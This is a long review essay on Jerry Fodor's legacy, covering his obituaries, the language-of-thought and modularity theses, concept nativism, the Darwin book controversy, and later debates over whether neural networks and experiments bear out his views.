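# Jerry Fodor's legacy in cognitive science and AI: obituaries and later assessments

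## What did Jerry Fodor claim, and how was he judged when he died?

Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher of mind and one of the founders of cognitive science, the joint study of thinking by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. He grew up in New York, graduated from Columbia University in 1956 and wrote his doctorate at Princeton under the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who was then developing an analogy between minds and computers. From 1959 to 1986 he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the linguist Noam Chomsky was a colleague and a major influence. After two years at the City University of New York, he moved in 1988 to Rutgers University in New Jersey, where he stayed for the rest of his career.

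When Fodor started out, behaviourism dominated American psychology. B. F. Skinner and his followers held that a science of the mind should study observable behaviour and the training that shapes it. Philosophers influenced by Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, for their own reasons, also doubted that beliefs and desires are hidden inner states that cause what people do. Fodor thought that they are, and that psychologists should find out how they work. In his view, if a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, the belief and the desire are real states inside her.

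### The claims

Fodor set out his own account in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He proposed that we think in an inner code with its own words and sentences. To believe that it is raining is to have a sentence with that meaning in the brain, playing the role of a belief. The code is innate and need not resemble any spoken language, and animals may well have one too. The hard question is how one thought leads to the next without a little reader in the head who understands the sentences, and Fodor took his answer from computing. A machine can get from "P and Q" to "P" by the shape of the symbols alone. Classical computation consists of such steps, which depend only on the form and arrangement of the symbols. Antoni Gomila (2018) explains in *Guía Fodor Sobre Jerry Fodor (1935-2017)* that Fodor held that reasoning, perception, learning and decision all work this way. Gomila also gives one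 reason for preferring sentences to pictures, which is that no picture can express that it is *not* raining, or that the match is off *if* it rains.

Fodor also tried to explain the meanings of mental symbols through causal links between the mind and the world. Horses activate the mental symbol HORSE. A muddy zebra sometimes activates it too, yet the symbol does not mean "horse or muddy zebra". *Jerry A. Fodor (1935 – 2017)*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses this example to present Fodor's explanation, which was that the zebra link depends on the horse link. Zebras would not activate the symbol unless horses did, but horses would activate it even if zebras never did.

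In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perceptual systems, including early vision and the parsing of speech, are modules. Each is fast and automatic, does a narrow job, and can't use information from the rest of the mind, a property he called informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Modules send their output to central cognition, the general reasoning people use to decide what to believe, which can draw on anything they know.

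Fodor's concept nativism was the claim that most readers found hardest to accept. On the usual account, a child learns a concept by forming a hypothesis and testing it on examples. But a child who tests whether "red triangle" applies to things that are red and triangular must already have the concepts RED and TRIANGLE. Learning of this kind can therefore produce only complex concepts, built from ones the child already has. Fodor held that nearly all concepts expressed by single words are simple, because attempts to define such words keep failing. He concluded that these concepts, even DOORKNOB, must be innate and that experience only triggers them. People called this "mad dog nativism", and Fodor knew how it sounded. In *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (2018), his friend Georges Rey, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, recalls that the philosopher Michael Devitt once offered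 Fodor what Devitt considered a better reading of the view. Fodor agreed that this was what he had meant, paused, and asked, "It's still pretty implausible, isn't it?"

Fodor's most important argument about artificial intelligence appeared in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture", a 1988 paper he wrote with the psychologist and computer scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Connectionists believed that neural networks explain cognition. These networks consist of simple units joined by weighted connections, which training adjusts. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If people think in an inner language, this is unsurprising, because both sentences are made of the same parts. They argued that a connectionist network gives no reason to expect it.

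Fodor's last major claim about the mind was that his own theory had limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker had defended a computational account of the whole mind in *How the Mind Works* (1997), and Fodor answered with *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He argued, as he had in 1983, that people test their beliefs against the evidence together rather than one at a time. David Lobina repeats an example in *Fodor's Legacy*, a review for the magazine Inference. The price of coffee in Yemen seems irrelevant to whether a baby will cry on Sunday morning, but it matters if her father owns shares in coffee and shouts when he reads bad news in the paper. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, and people also consider how simple or conservative their whole set of beliefs would be after a change. Classical computation is local, meaning that each step depends only on the form of the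 symbols it processes. Fodor concluded that classical computation might be necessary for central cognition but was probably not sufficient.

### What the obituaries agreed on

Fodor died on 29 November 2017, aged 82. The New York Times wrote that his work was "widely credited with having helped seed the emerging discipline of cognitive science", as excerpted in *Obituary Note* by Shelf Awareness, a book-trade newsletter. The excerpt describes him as applying "20th-century computer technology" to age-old puzzles about how the mind is built. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Jerry A. Fodor* has the same sentence with "computer techniques" instead. "Techniques" fits his work better, because he took from computing a way of handling symbols, not a particular machine.

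Fodor's colleagues at Rutgers gave him more credit. Ernest Lepore, a frequent co-author, says in the Shelf Awareness notice that Fodor "basically created the field of philosophy of psychology". In Rutgers University's own notice, *Among the late 20th and early 21st centuries' "Most Important Philosophers of Mind"*, Lepore describes him as "pretty much creating the field of cognitive science along the way". These are different fields, and the second claim is stronger than Chomsky's in the same notice. Chomsky called Fodor "one of the founders" and said his computational theory of mind was for years the "gold standard". Barry Loewer, who chaired the Rutgers philosophy department, credited him with undoing the behaviourist and Wittgensteinian consensus. That seems fair, though Carlos Muñoz-Suárez (2017), in *Try to Fodor yourself… a bit!*, divides the credit for the first attacks on that consensus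 among Putnam, Chomsky, Daniel Dennett and others.

Most of these people loved Fodor, and their tributes reflect it. In *In Memory of My Dear Friend and Collaborator*, published by the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, Pylyshyn wrote of "a tectonic shift in the field of cognitive studies" and of arguments so loud that the two men's wives left the house. Rey had known Fodor since 1974, when he went to Fodor's MIT seminar to defend Wittgenstein and the logician W. V. Quine and lost the argument. Within days of Fodor's death, he wrote in *A Remembrance of Jerry Fodor, 1935-2017* (2017) that Fodor was "indisputably the most important philosopher of psychology of his generation". In his longer memoir, Rey cited some outside support, a 2016 poll by the philosopher Brian Leiter that ranked Fodor first among philosophers of mind since the Second World War.

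Fodor's opponents were nearly as warm as his supporters, and their praise is better evidence of his standing. Daniel Hutto, whom Muñoz-Suárez describes as a "radical detractor" of Fodor's theory of mind, called him the perfect sparring partner in *Jerry Fodor (1935-2017)*, a notice for Philosophy Now. Rey quotes Dennett, who had argued with Fodor for decades, as saying in 1991 that most philosophers are like old beds, in which anyone who jumps on them sinks into qualifications, whereas "Fodor is like a trampoline". Gomila, quoting from memory, compares Fodor to the mattress instead. The speakers at a memorial session in January 2019 were Dennett, Pinker and the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, all of whom had disagreed with him at length, according to Rutgers University's *Jerry Fodor launched a golden age at philosophy department* (2019). Carey called him the most important builder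 of bridges between philosophy, psychology and linguistics, and said that without him she would not have thought about the issues as she does. Dennett said that anyone who disliked one of Fodor's claims had to show what was wrong with it, which "was not easy to do".

Fodor's critics praised his arguing and what it did for their own work, but that praise doesn't amount to saying he was right. Muñoz-Suárez, who admired him enormously, accepts that Fodor's theories may come to look like "outdated products" and sees his legacy in his courage and prose.

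Samir Chopra, in *Jerry Fodor And Philosophical Practice*, admired Fodor's writing but "deplored the way he did philosophy", meaning his put-downs and sarcastic objections in seminars. Lepore acknowledged that Fodor could be rough but said "it was never personal". Rey largely agrees, but adds that others may have felt differently. Gomila, whom Fodor helped generously as a student, even lending him the deposit on a flat, still calls him fearsome and suspects that this is why he supervised few theses and left few direct disciples. The London Review of Books' *Jerry Fodor 1935-2017* (2017) counts thirty pieces he wrote for the paper, many of them explaining how the book under review had got everything wrong.

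### Where they differed

The obituaries differ most clearly on connectionism. In *Jerry Fodor died yesterday* (2017), on the blog Faculty of Language, the linguist Norbert Hornstein wrote that Fodor had led "the good fight" against empiricism, the view that the mind gets its structure mainly from experience. Hornstein, who works in Chomsky's tradition and shares Fodor's dislike of empiricism, counted connectionism as a form of it, along with behaviourism and radical versions of natural selection. A friend's obituary in The Philosophers' Magazine instead mentioned Fodor's opposition to connectionism as a sign that he "wasn't always in tune with the science of his day". The friend also thought Fodor was wrong to resist brain imaging, though usefully sceptical of the hype around it.

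Rey makes a smaller admission of the same sort in his memoir. With his wife, the linguist Janet Dean Fodor, and the psychologist Merrill Garrett, Fodor had looked for signs that people mentally break words down into definitions as they hear them. If so, words with complex definitions should take listeners longer to process. The researchers found no such delay, which fit Fodor's view that words have no inner definitions. Rey writes that the result was much discussed at the time but has not remained influential.

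Gomila's is the only one of these appraisals that goes through Fodor's claims and reports how widely each was accepted. He says that cognitive psychologists in the 1980s took the language of thought for granted, but most of them rejected Fodor's nativism. Fodor's pessimism about central cognition was also rejected, even though researchers had made almost no progress on the problem behind it. His theory of meaning had hardly any followers. When Gomila last saw him, in Barcelona in January 2010, Fodor was complaining that cognitive science was moving ever further from his proposals. Gomila agrees that it had moved away, but does not think this makes Fodor less important.

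Gomila also argues that nearly everything in Fodor depends on the premise that mental processes are inferences. If learning is inference, the learner needs a medium in which to frame hypotheses, and nativism follows. Without that premise, nativism loses its support, but rejecting the premise for perception and memory too weakens the case for an inner language. According to Gomila, Fodor despaired that people accepted the language of thought without the nativism, as if one could stand without the other. Rey says flatly that one can. All concepts might be innate without being sentences in an inner code, and a mind with an inner code might build its concepts out of perceptual ones. The two are perhaps talking about different things, since Rey is right that neither hypothesis logically requires the other, but Gomila is describing Fodor's arguments for them, which do share a premise.

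The obituarists say very little about artificial intelligence. The New York Times lists it among the fields with which Fodor's work dovetailed. Gomila mentions in passing that Fodor's picture of the mind was connected with developments in AI, and Pylyshyn recalls defending computer scientists to him more than they needed. Rey says the most. He points out that a believer in the language of thought need not find most AI research illuminating, because its aim is largely to build machines that solve problems, whether or not they do it as people do. He also remarks that the limits of AI had borne Fodor out. Later writers on AI would cite Fodor's 1988 paper with Pylyshyn more than anything else of his in this debate, but Rey gives it one sentence, Gomila only includes it in a list, and Pylyshyn does not name it.

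### *What Darwin Got Wrong*

The obituarists had most trouble with *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which Fodor wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. Fodor was an atheist and accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but he objected to the phrase "selected for". Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, and any creature with one trait has the other. Biologists say that selection favoured hearts for the pumping. Fodor asked what in nature makes this true, when the same animals have both traits and so leave the same offspring. A breeder could select for one trait by having it in mind, but nature has no mind. A law about the trait would also settle the matter, but Fodor argued that in general there are no such laws. In Rey's illustration, it is the whole polar bear that beats its rivals, not its fur, girth or claws taken singly.

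The obvious reply to Fodor is that pumping moves the blood and thumping does not, so only pumping helps the animal survive. Fodor had to show that this causal difference was not enough to answer his argument. According to Gomila, he persuaded few people and was mocked, though he was usually the one mocking others.

Some of the notices left out the criticism of the book. Rutgers University said that a number of biologists had reviewed it favourably, but mentioned no critics. The Princeton Alumni Weekly took the book as proof of a "fearless willingness to disagree with accepted beliefs" whenever his research pointed the other way, which assumes that his research did point the other way, the very point in dispute. The Philosophers' Magazine was franker, saying that he "fell out badly with much of the scientific community", that the outrage often obscured the subtleties, and that his reputation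 suffered. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American body that defends the teaching of evolution, gave the fullest list of objectors, naming the philosophers Michael Ruse and Elliott Sober and the biologists Jerry Coyne and Douglas Futuyma. In fairness to Fodor, it also noted that the creationists who applauded him often left out his acceptance of common descent.

Rey is the book's most careful defender. He declines to judge the biology and calls Fodor's claims characteristically hyperbolic. But he says the central argument is about what it takes to explain something, so biological facts alone are unlikely to refute it. That is a reason to read the argument patiently, though it doesn't make the argument good. Rey also refers readers to replies by Ned Block and Philip Kitcher and by Peter Godfrey-Smith, without claiming that Fodor had rebutted them.

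### The collective appraisals

Two collections assess Fodor's work at greater length. The first, *On Concepts, Modules, and Language* (2017), edited by Roberto de Almeida and Lila Gleitman, appeared about two months before his death. It is largely the work of people close to him. De Almeida took his doctorate under Fodor, and the contributors include Janet Dean Fodor, Chomsky, Pylyshyn, Lepore, Garrett and Piattelli-Palmarini. Lobina, who reviewed the book for Inference, also wrote one of its chapters with José García-Albea.

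Eight of the twelve chapters concern modules, especially the one for understanding language, and by Lobina's account they find that much of the evidence, properly weighed, fits Fodor's thesis. Fernanda Ferreira and James Nye, for instance, argue that the system that parses sentences can use several kinds of linguistic information but nothing from general memory. Chomsky's chapter is more of a challenge to the thesis. The publisher's description, carried by 49th Shelf (2017), presents it as his first direct comparison of his and Fodor's notions of a module. He argues that knowledge of a language can't belong only to a perceptual system, because people also produce language, often silently to themselves. He assigns this knowledge to a part of the central system that handles first-language learning and is separate from the systems for understanding and producing speech.

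The other four chapters deal with concepts and the inner language. Piattelli-Palmarini restates the argument that people cannot learn what they cannot already represent. On this view, someone without the concept EVERY could list mortal men indefinitely and never reach the thought that every man is mortal. Mary Potter writes on how quickly the mind accesses concepts, Lobina and García-Albea on the format of thought, and the neuroscientist Randy Gallistel on what in the brain could carry out the computations. None of the twelve titles mentions neural networks.

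The journal Theoria followed with a special issue, *The Philosophical Legacy of Jerry Fodor* (2020). It has five papers by seven scholars, and the editor, David Rey (2020), acknowledges in his *Guest editor's presentation* that they leave out other Fodorian topics. The papers are also more critical. One is about what global aphasia, a severe loss of language, means for the language of thought. Another gives the background to the systematicity arguments, and a third is about how an inner language could handle demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that". A fourth concerns Fodor's view that psychology need not reduce to physics even though everything mental is physical. According to its title, the argument "does not work".

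The fifth, Louise Antony's *Not rational, but not brutely causal either* (2020), returns to the doorknob example. If experience merely triggers an innate concept, it is odd that people so regularly get the concept DOORKNOB from encountering doorknobs and not from encountering unrelated things. Fodor had recognised this problem himself. He thought people could acquire a concept only through a rational process, in which they weigh evidence, or through a brute causal one. Antony argues for a third kind of process, which she calls "intelligible-causal", and offers it as a better answer than Fodor's own.

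## Has the language of thought held up?

Fodor first argued for an inner language on the grounds that the best psychological theories of the early 1970s treated deciding, perceiving and learning as kinds of computing. On such a theory, a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella works out what would happen if she did and if she didn't, and compares the two. So she needs some way to represent actions she hasn't taken. A child testing hypotheses about a new concept likewise needs some way to represent those hypotheses. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, quotes the key line from Fodor's 1975 book, "Computation presupposes a medium of computation: a representational system". Fodor concluded that psychologists who accepted the theories had to accept the medium too.

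The argument makes a good case for representations, but it doesn't show that they are sentences, since maps and pictures are representations too. Fodor's defenders used to call his hypothesis the "only game in town", partly because its main rivals, the early connectionist models, seemed to have no structured representations. In the main recent defence, *The best game in town* (2022), the philosophers Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum give up that claim. They accept that people also think in images, maps and other formats, and argue only that an inner language best explains a wide range of experimental results.

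### Six marks of an inner language

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for six features:

- Discrete constituents: in "That is a pink square object", one can delete "square" and leave everything else in place. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
- Role-filler independence: "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
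- Predicate–argument structure: "John smokes" applies a predicate to a subject, and the result is true or false.
- Logical operators: a thinker with symbols for OR and NOT can go from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", whatever A and B are.
- Inferential promiscuity: the thinker can use the representation in reasoning, automatically and without speech. Bumblebees that have learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar will roll a nearer ball of another colour instead.
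- Abstract conceptual content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

An inner language might lack some of these marks. The prediction is that they tend to occur together, which would be surprising without an inner language. The three philosophers looked for them in perception, in infants and animals, and in fast automatic judgement, where talking to oneself in English is least likely.

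### The experiments

Many vision scientists think the visual system keeps a temporary record, called an object file, of each object it is tracking. In a standard experiment, people see a feature on each of two objects. The features vanish, the objects move, and one feature comes back. People identify it faster if it returns on the object that had it before. According to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Gordon and Irwin found the same advantage when people first saw a picture of an apple and then the word "apple", but not when the two items were merely associated, such as bread and butter. So the file seems to hold the category APPLE, not just the apple's appearance. In related memory experiments, people forget whether a book was open while remembering its colour, and sometimes attach one object's features to another, which suggests that the record has separate parts.

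The experiments on adult reasoning use arguments such as "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly," which is valid but has a false conclusion. When people are asked only whether the conclusion is believable, they take longer to reject "Penguins fly" if it follows from the premises than if it doesn't, even though validity is irrelevant to the question. They remain sensitive to logical form even while a second task occupies their memory.

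Kurdi and Dunham tested snap attitudes in a similar way. They told people that a green circle would mean someone called Ibbonif was trustworthy and a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious, then showed them one of the shapes. On a speeded test, people's attitudes to Ibbonif matched what the shape implied. If such attitudes were mere associations, "trustworthy" and "malicious" should have cancelled out.

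These adult results are the most convincing of the set, because association alone doesn't easily explain them. But the participants were language users reading sentences, so the results can't show that the structure existed before language.

Infants and animals could show that, but the evidence from them is weaker. If an experimenter hides a treat in one of two cups and shows that one is empty, many animals choose the other. They may be reasoning "A or B, not A, so B", or they may only think "maybe A" and "maybe B", and drop "maybe A" when they see that A is empty. Mody and Carey therefore added a second treat and a second pair of cups. Once the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner certainly holds a treat, while each cup in the other pair only might. A subject choosing at random among the remaining three would pick the certain cup a third of the time. Griffin, an African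 grey parrot, chose it on nearly every trial and did better than five-year-olds.

In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Susan Carey (2023) thinks that young children and chimpanzees use something simpler than logic when they choose between cups. Children of two and a half choose the cup certain to hold a treat exactly half the time, and so do chimpanzees. On her account, they imagine the treat in one cup of the uncertain pair and then consider that cup no worse than the certain one, which requires no mental symbol for OR or POSSIBLE.

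Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply to the commentaries in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*. They point to Griffin's near-perfect score and to an easier task with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds were right about 90% of the time. Both sides agree that the question is still open.

The psychologist Fei Xu objected to the evidence on infants' categories. In an experiment she ran with Carey in 1996, a duck and then a ball came out from behind a screen. Twelve-month-olds expected two objects behind it, but ten-month-olds did not, as if they hadn't used the difference between a duck and a ball. The defenders of the language of thought cite a later study in which four-month-olds passed a similar test after seeing what each object was for, such as a marker being used to draw. Xu replied that distinguishing very broad kinds,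 such as objects and agents, is not the same as having ordinary categories like KNIFE. She also suggested that language might give object representations their sentence-like structure. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that the evidence for ordinary categories before twelve months is not decisive. They suspect that younger infants register the category but fail to use it when working out how many objects are hidden.

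In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), Gary Lupyan objects that people are worse at this sort of thinking than they should be if they had an inner logic. Rules of the form "one or the other but not both" are notoriously hard to learn. In a task he ran with Lilia Rissman, about 40% of participants failed to discover a category based on who was acting and who was acted on. Those who discovered it treated some agents as better examples than others, which is odd if AGENT is a fixed role that anything can fill.

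The authors respond that many errors come from the way the mind stores and uses beliefs, and that the inner operators may differ from those of textbook logic. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If memory limits explain the failures and the operators need not match any known logic, it is unclear what result would count against the hypothesis.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers thinks there are two language of thought hypotheses, and that the article supports only the weaker one. His objection would matter even if all these experiments showed what their defenders say.

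Chalmers gives the example of judging that Biden is president. Someone who makes this judgement combines a representation of Biden with a representation of being president, and can use the first again in judging that Biden is from Delaware. Anyone who accepts this much accepts the representational hypothesis, that thoughts have sentence-like structure. Chalmers accepts it, believes that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists do too, and traces it back to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. But the hypothesis leaves open how the mind gets from one thought to the next.

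Fodor held that thinking is computation on the symbols themselves, a view called the computational hypothesis, which Chalmers rejects. On this hypothesis, the symbol BIDEN is both the smallest unit that has a meaning and the smallest unit that the computation works on. Nothing inside the symbol affects the processing, much as the shape of the letter *x* makes no difference in algebra.

In neural networks, the units that represent things differ from the units that the computation operates on. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own. It may represent "Biden is president" as a row of such lists, which has separate parts in a definite order, as a sentence does. But the model computes by doing arithmetic on the individual numbers, none of which stands for Biden. A system can therefore have sentence-like representations without computing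 on symbols in Fodor's sense.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a neural network does handle structured thoughts, it is merely the machinery on which a symbolic program runs. Chalmers answers that one algorithm implements another only if it is a more detailed version of it and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, as a calculator's circuits do for long addition. He denies that the interesting neural networks implement symbolic programs this way. A network may have operations that join BIDEN to PRESIDENT or separate them, but these are a tiny fraction of what it can do. It can also transform the whole representation at once without first taking it apart. Chalmers thinks that these whole-representation operations largely explain what networks can do, and that no symbolic program could match it. If he is right, the networks are not implementing symbolic programs.

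Chalmers is right that a network can handle structured thoughts without implementing a symbolic program. He also makes the stronger claim that the interesting networks never implement one, and whether that is true depends on what researchers find inside them. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think some networks may simply implement traditional symbolic systems, though they expect the truth to lie between that and a complete break with symbols.

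Chalmers points out that none of the six marks in Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' article requires computation on symbols. They could add a seventh that does, but he thinks strong evidence for it would be much harder to find. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that at least four of their marks concern how representations combine, which is a kind of computing. They add that their experiments show people using the structure of their thoughts as they track objects and draw conclusions. But they allow that all this might be carried out by smaller steps that involve no symbols. That concedes most of what Chalmers wanted, since he denies only that symbols are the basic units on which the mind computes, not that the structure of a thought affects what people do with it.

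### Are concepts innate?

The three philosophers also reject Fodor's nativism. They say they don't have to agree that every word-sized concept is unlearned, and they complain that Fodor left developmental psychologists almost nothing to study except when concepts are triggered.

Fodor's argument that a child can't test a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it is most persuasive for logical concepts. A child could learn OR by learning that "p or q" means "if not p, then q", but only if she already had IF and NOT. Cesana-Arlotti (2023), in *The reemergence of the language-of-thought hypothesis*, concludes that a mind that learns one logical notion must start with others at least as powerful.

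Computer models of concept learning show how far a learner can get from such a start. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman used examples to teach adults invented words, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. They compared people's responses with those of programs that built candidate definitions from different sets of basic operations. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that programs that only compared new objects with old examples matched people poorly. Programs with AND, OR, NOT and IF built in matched them better, and adding "all" and "some" improved the match further. Lupyan points out that Piantadosi later argued that even AND and OR can be learned. But Piantadosi's learner starts with other operations powerful enough to define them, so Cesana-Arlotti's point that some rich starting equipment is needed still seems right.

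It doesn't follow that the concept DOORKNOB is innate. Most researchers reject that conclusion, partly because it is hard to see how evolution could have supplied a concept for something that didn't yet exist.

Carey's theory of bootstrapping describes how children could build new concepts from simpler abilities. A child first memorizes "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. She slowly connects the first few words with groups of one, two and three things, which she can already tell apart. She then notices that each word means one more thing than the word before it, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. She can now think about exactly seven things, which neither her early sense of small groups nor the memorized list had allowed her to do.

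A follower of Fodor can object that the learner must already have had the concept ONE MORE to notice the pattern, so SEVEN is just a new combination of old parts. One could also say that she has only learned new facts about number. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, acknowledges that it is generally difficult to separate what fixes a concept's meaning from what people merely believe about the things it stands for.

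In *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought alone*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer a simpler answer for concepts like DOORKNOB. They suggest that a mental symbol may stand for a bundle of features that people regularly encounter together. If so, a child who keeps finding round, graspable things on doors can give them a new symbol without defining it. The symbol would be simple, as Fodor thought, but still learned, which his argument was meant to rule out.

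Fodor's observation that most words resist definition has held up much better than what he inferred from it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues still think concepts are "genuine atoms of thought". Lupyan, who rejects nearly everything else in Fodor, finds that people treat even TRIANGLE and ODD as fuzzy.

But a concept might have internal structure without having a definition. Oved and colleagues point out that one can throw a book, meaning the object, or like a book, usually meaning its contents. Many words shift meaning in regular ways like this, and linguists have argued that the regularity makes sense only if the concepts have parts. Fodor dismissed the problem, but his recent defenders don't. They offer the sentence "Parched and belligerent, Mary drank the bottle and then smashed it", and leave open whether "bottle" expresses several concepts or a single concept that leads to several bodies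 of information in memory.

### Which version has support?

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, one of Fodor's harshest recent critics, accepts in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) that some thoughts are sentence-like. People who understand an ambiguous sentence must represent structure that isn't in the sounds, and many people think in inner speech. His version of the hypothesis is narrower than that of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues because it ties these thoughts closely to natural language. He also denies that their six marks, even all together, would establish a language-like format. For example, an animal that picks the right cup has done something equivalent to using "or" and "not", but a simple neural network can do that without a symbol for either.

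Piccinini considers Fodor's own version ruled out. It requires the brain to store symbols digitally, as strings of clearly distinct states, and to have the machinery to process them. He argues that brains compute with graded signals and have no such machinery. In a 2005 letter to Piccinini, Fodor agreed that neural processes don't look digital, but concluded that "what is usually characterized as computational neurology isn't computational".

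Two readers of Piccinini's paper objected that large groups of neurons might together behave like a symbol system, whatever single neurons do. He replied that this would require a computer with stored programs, and that the brain isn't one. His reply seems hasty, since a group of neurons could settle into one of a fixed set of states without any stored program. It is therefore too strong to say that the language of thought has been "ruled out", but it is up to Fodor's defenders to find such states in the brain.

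Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples, abilities that researchers used to treat as signs of symbols in the mind. Behaviour alone is therefore no longer enough to show that people think in symbols. In their view, symbols still describe the problems that minds solve, much as aerodynamics describes what any wing has to do. Whether people solve those problems by operating on symbols is a separate question, which they say needs new kinds of evidence.

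The representational version therefore has wide support for adult humans, including from people who reject most of Fodor's theory, but its extension to infants and animals is still disputed. The computational version, which Fodor cared about most, has no comparable support, and his claim that nearly all word-sized concepts are innate has even less support.

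## Have his views on modules and on the limits of computation held up?

Fodor's views on modules and on general reasoning depend on each other. He thought a module works well because it can ignore most of what a person knows, and that general reasoning is hard to explain because it can't safely ignore any of it. The evidence on modules comes from experiments on people, but some of the evidence on general reasoning now comes from machines, and it is less clear what that shows about people.

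### What makes something a module

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, was reviving an old idea, that the mind consists of distinct faculties. He joked that it was "getting to be respectable again after centuries of hanging around with phrenologists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* counts nine features in his description of a module:

- Domain specificity: it handles one kind of input, such as speech.
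- Mandatory operation: people can't choose to hear their own language as mere noise.
- Limited central access: the rest of the mind gets the result but little of the working.
- Speed.
- Informational encapsulation: it can't use what the person knows or believes elsewhere.
- Shallow outputs: the result is fairly simple, such as an object's shape.
- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own brain circuits.
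- Characteristic breakdown: damage impairs it in specific ways.
- Characteristic development: it matures at its own pace and in a set order.

Fodor expected a module to have most of these features to some interesting degree, and treated encapsulation as central. Pylyshyn later argued that encapsulation is the real mark of a module and that the other features tend to come with it.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows what encapsulation means. People who know that the two lines are equal still see them as unequal, so the visual system apparently can't use that knowledge, even though it would correct the mistake. Fodor saw an advantage in this, because a system that draws on little information is fast and can show people things they neither expect nor want to see.

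But one illusion shows only that one belief fails to change one experience. The dispute since then has been over whether other beliefs, desires and moods change experience.

### Do beliefs change what people see?

In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than worthless discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. Later researchers could repeat the result only when people judged the coins from memory. Interest had faded by the 1970s but returned in the 1990s. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report similar effects, such as hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks and objects looking closer to people who want them. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these papers gives good evidence that thought changes what people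 see.

In one test, Firestone and Scholl re-examined a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original study, people thought about ethical or unethical actions and then rated the room's brightness on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If thinking about unethical actions darkened everything in view, it would darken the patches too, and both groups would choose the same patch. The people who had thought about unethical actions still chose a darker one. So the room can't have looked darker to them, and the result must come from how they made or reported the judgement.

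Firestone and Scholl call the mistake the El Greco fallacy, after an old theory that the painter elongated his figures because an eye defect stretched everything he saw. The theory fails because the defect would also have stretched his view of the canvas, and the two distortions would have cancelled out.

Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a study in which people holding a wide rod judged a gap between two poles to be narrower. People still gave the narrower estimate when they matched the gap with a second gap, even though the second gap should also have looked narrower if the rod had changed their perception. Firestone and Scholl traced the effect to the demands of the task.

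They defend a limited claim. When several beeps make a single flash of light seem to flicker, they don't count this as thought affecting sight, because it happens quickly and involuntarily. They also exclude cases where people only change what reaches the eye, such as by closing it. Attention is harder to classify. If wanting something makes a person attend to it, and attending makes it look different, one could say that desire has changed either the input to vision or vision itself.

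Lupyan, whose experiments were among those criticized, objected that renaming an effect "attention" or "memory" doesn't show that perception was unaffected. *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017), a commentary by psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, criticizes Firestone and Scholl for treating vision as if it worked without any context.

The re-tests are convincing about the studies they cover, but they can't refute all of the more than 175 papers at issue. Firestone and Scholl's sweeping conclusion depends on the same few faults recurring in the rest. Still, by 2013 the philosopher Andy Clark was denying any real distinction between perception and belief, which now looks premature. Fodor's claim that vision is encapsulated is better supported than it seemed then.

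### Is language a module?

Fodor's claim that understanding speech is modular has held up less well. Some of his early evidence came from experiments he published with Thomas Bever in 1965. They played a click during a sentence and asked listeners where it had come. Listeners tended to place the click closer to a boundary between phrases than it was, as if the mind resisted interrupting a phrase. Rey says that neither this work nor Fodor's later search for signs that listeners break words into definitions has remained influential. He says this is because the gap between what people know about their language and how they process it in real time is much wider than Fodor and his colleagues believed.

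In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Steven Pinker says that few specialists think parsing is as modular as Fodor did, but he suspects that Fodor "was probably not completely wrong". He supports this with the sentence "Ashley said that Sue will leave yesterday". It sounds contradictory, although it could sensibly mean that Ashley spoke yesterday, and knowing what the speaker must have meant doesn't help the listener hear it that way.

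Brain imaging supports a separate language system, though not quite the one Fodor proposed. Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev review the evidence in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (2024). They describe a set of connected areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to both spoken and written language. These areas respond little to arithmetic, music or logic puzzles.

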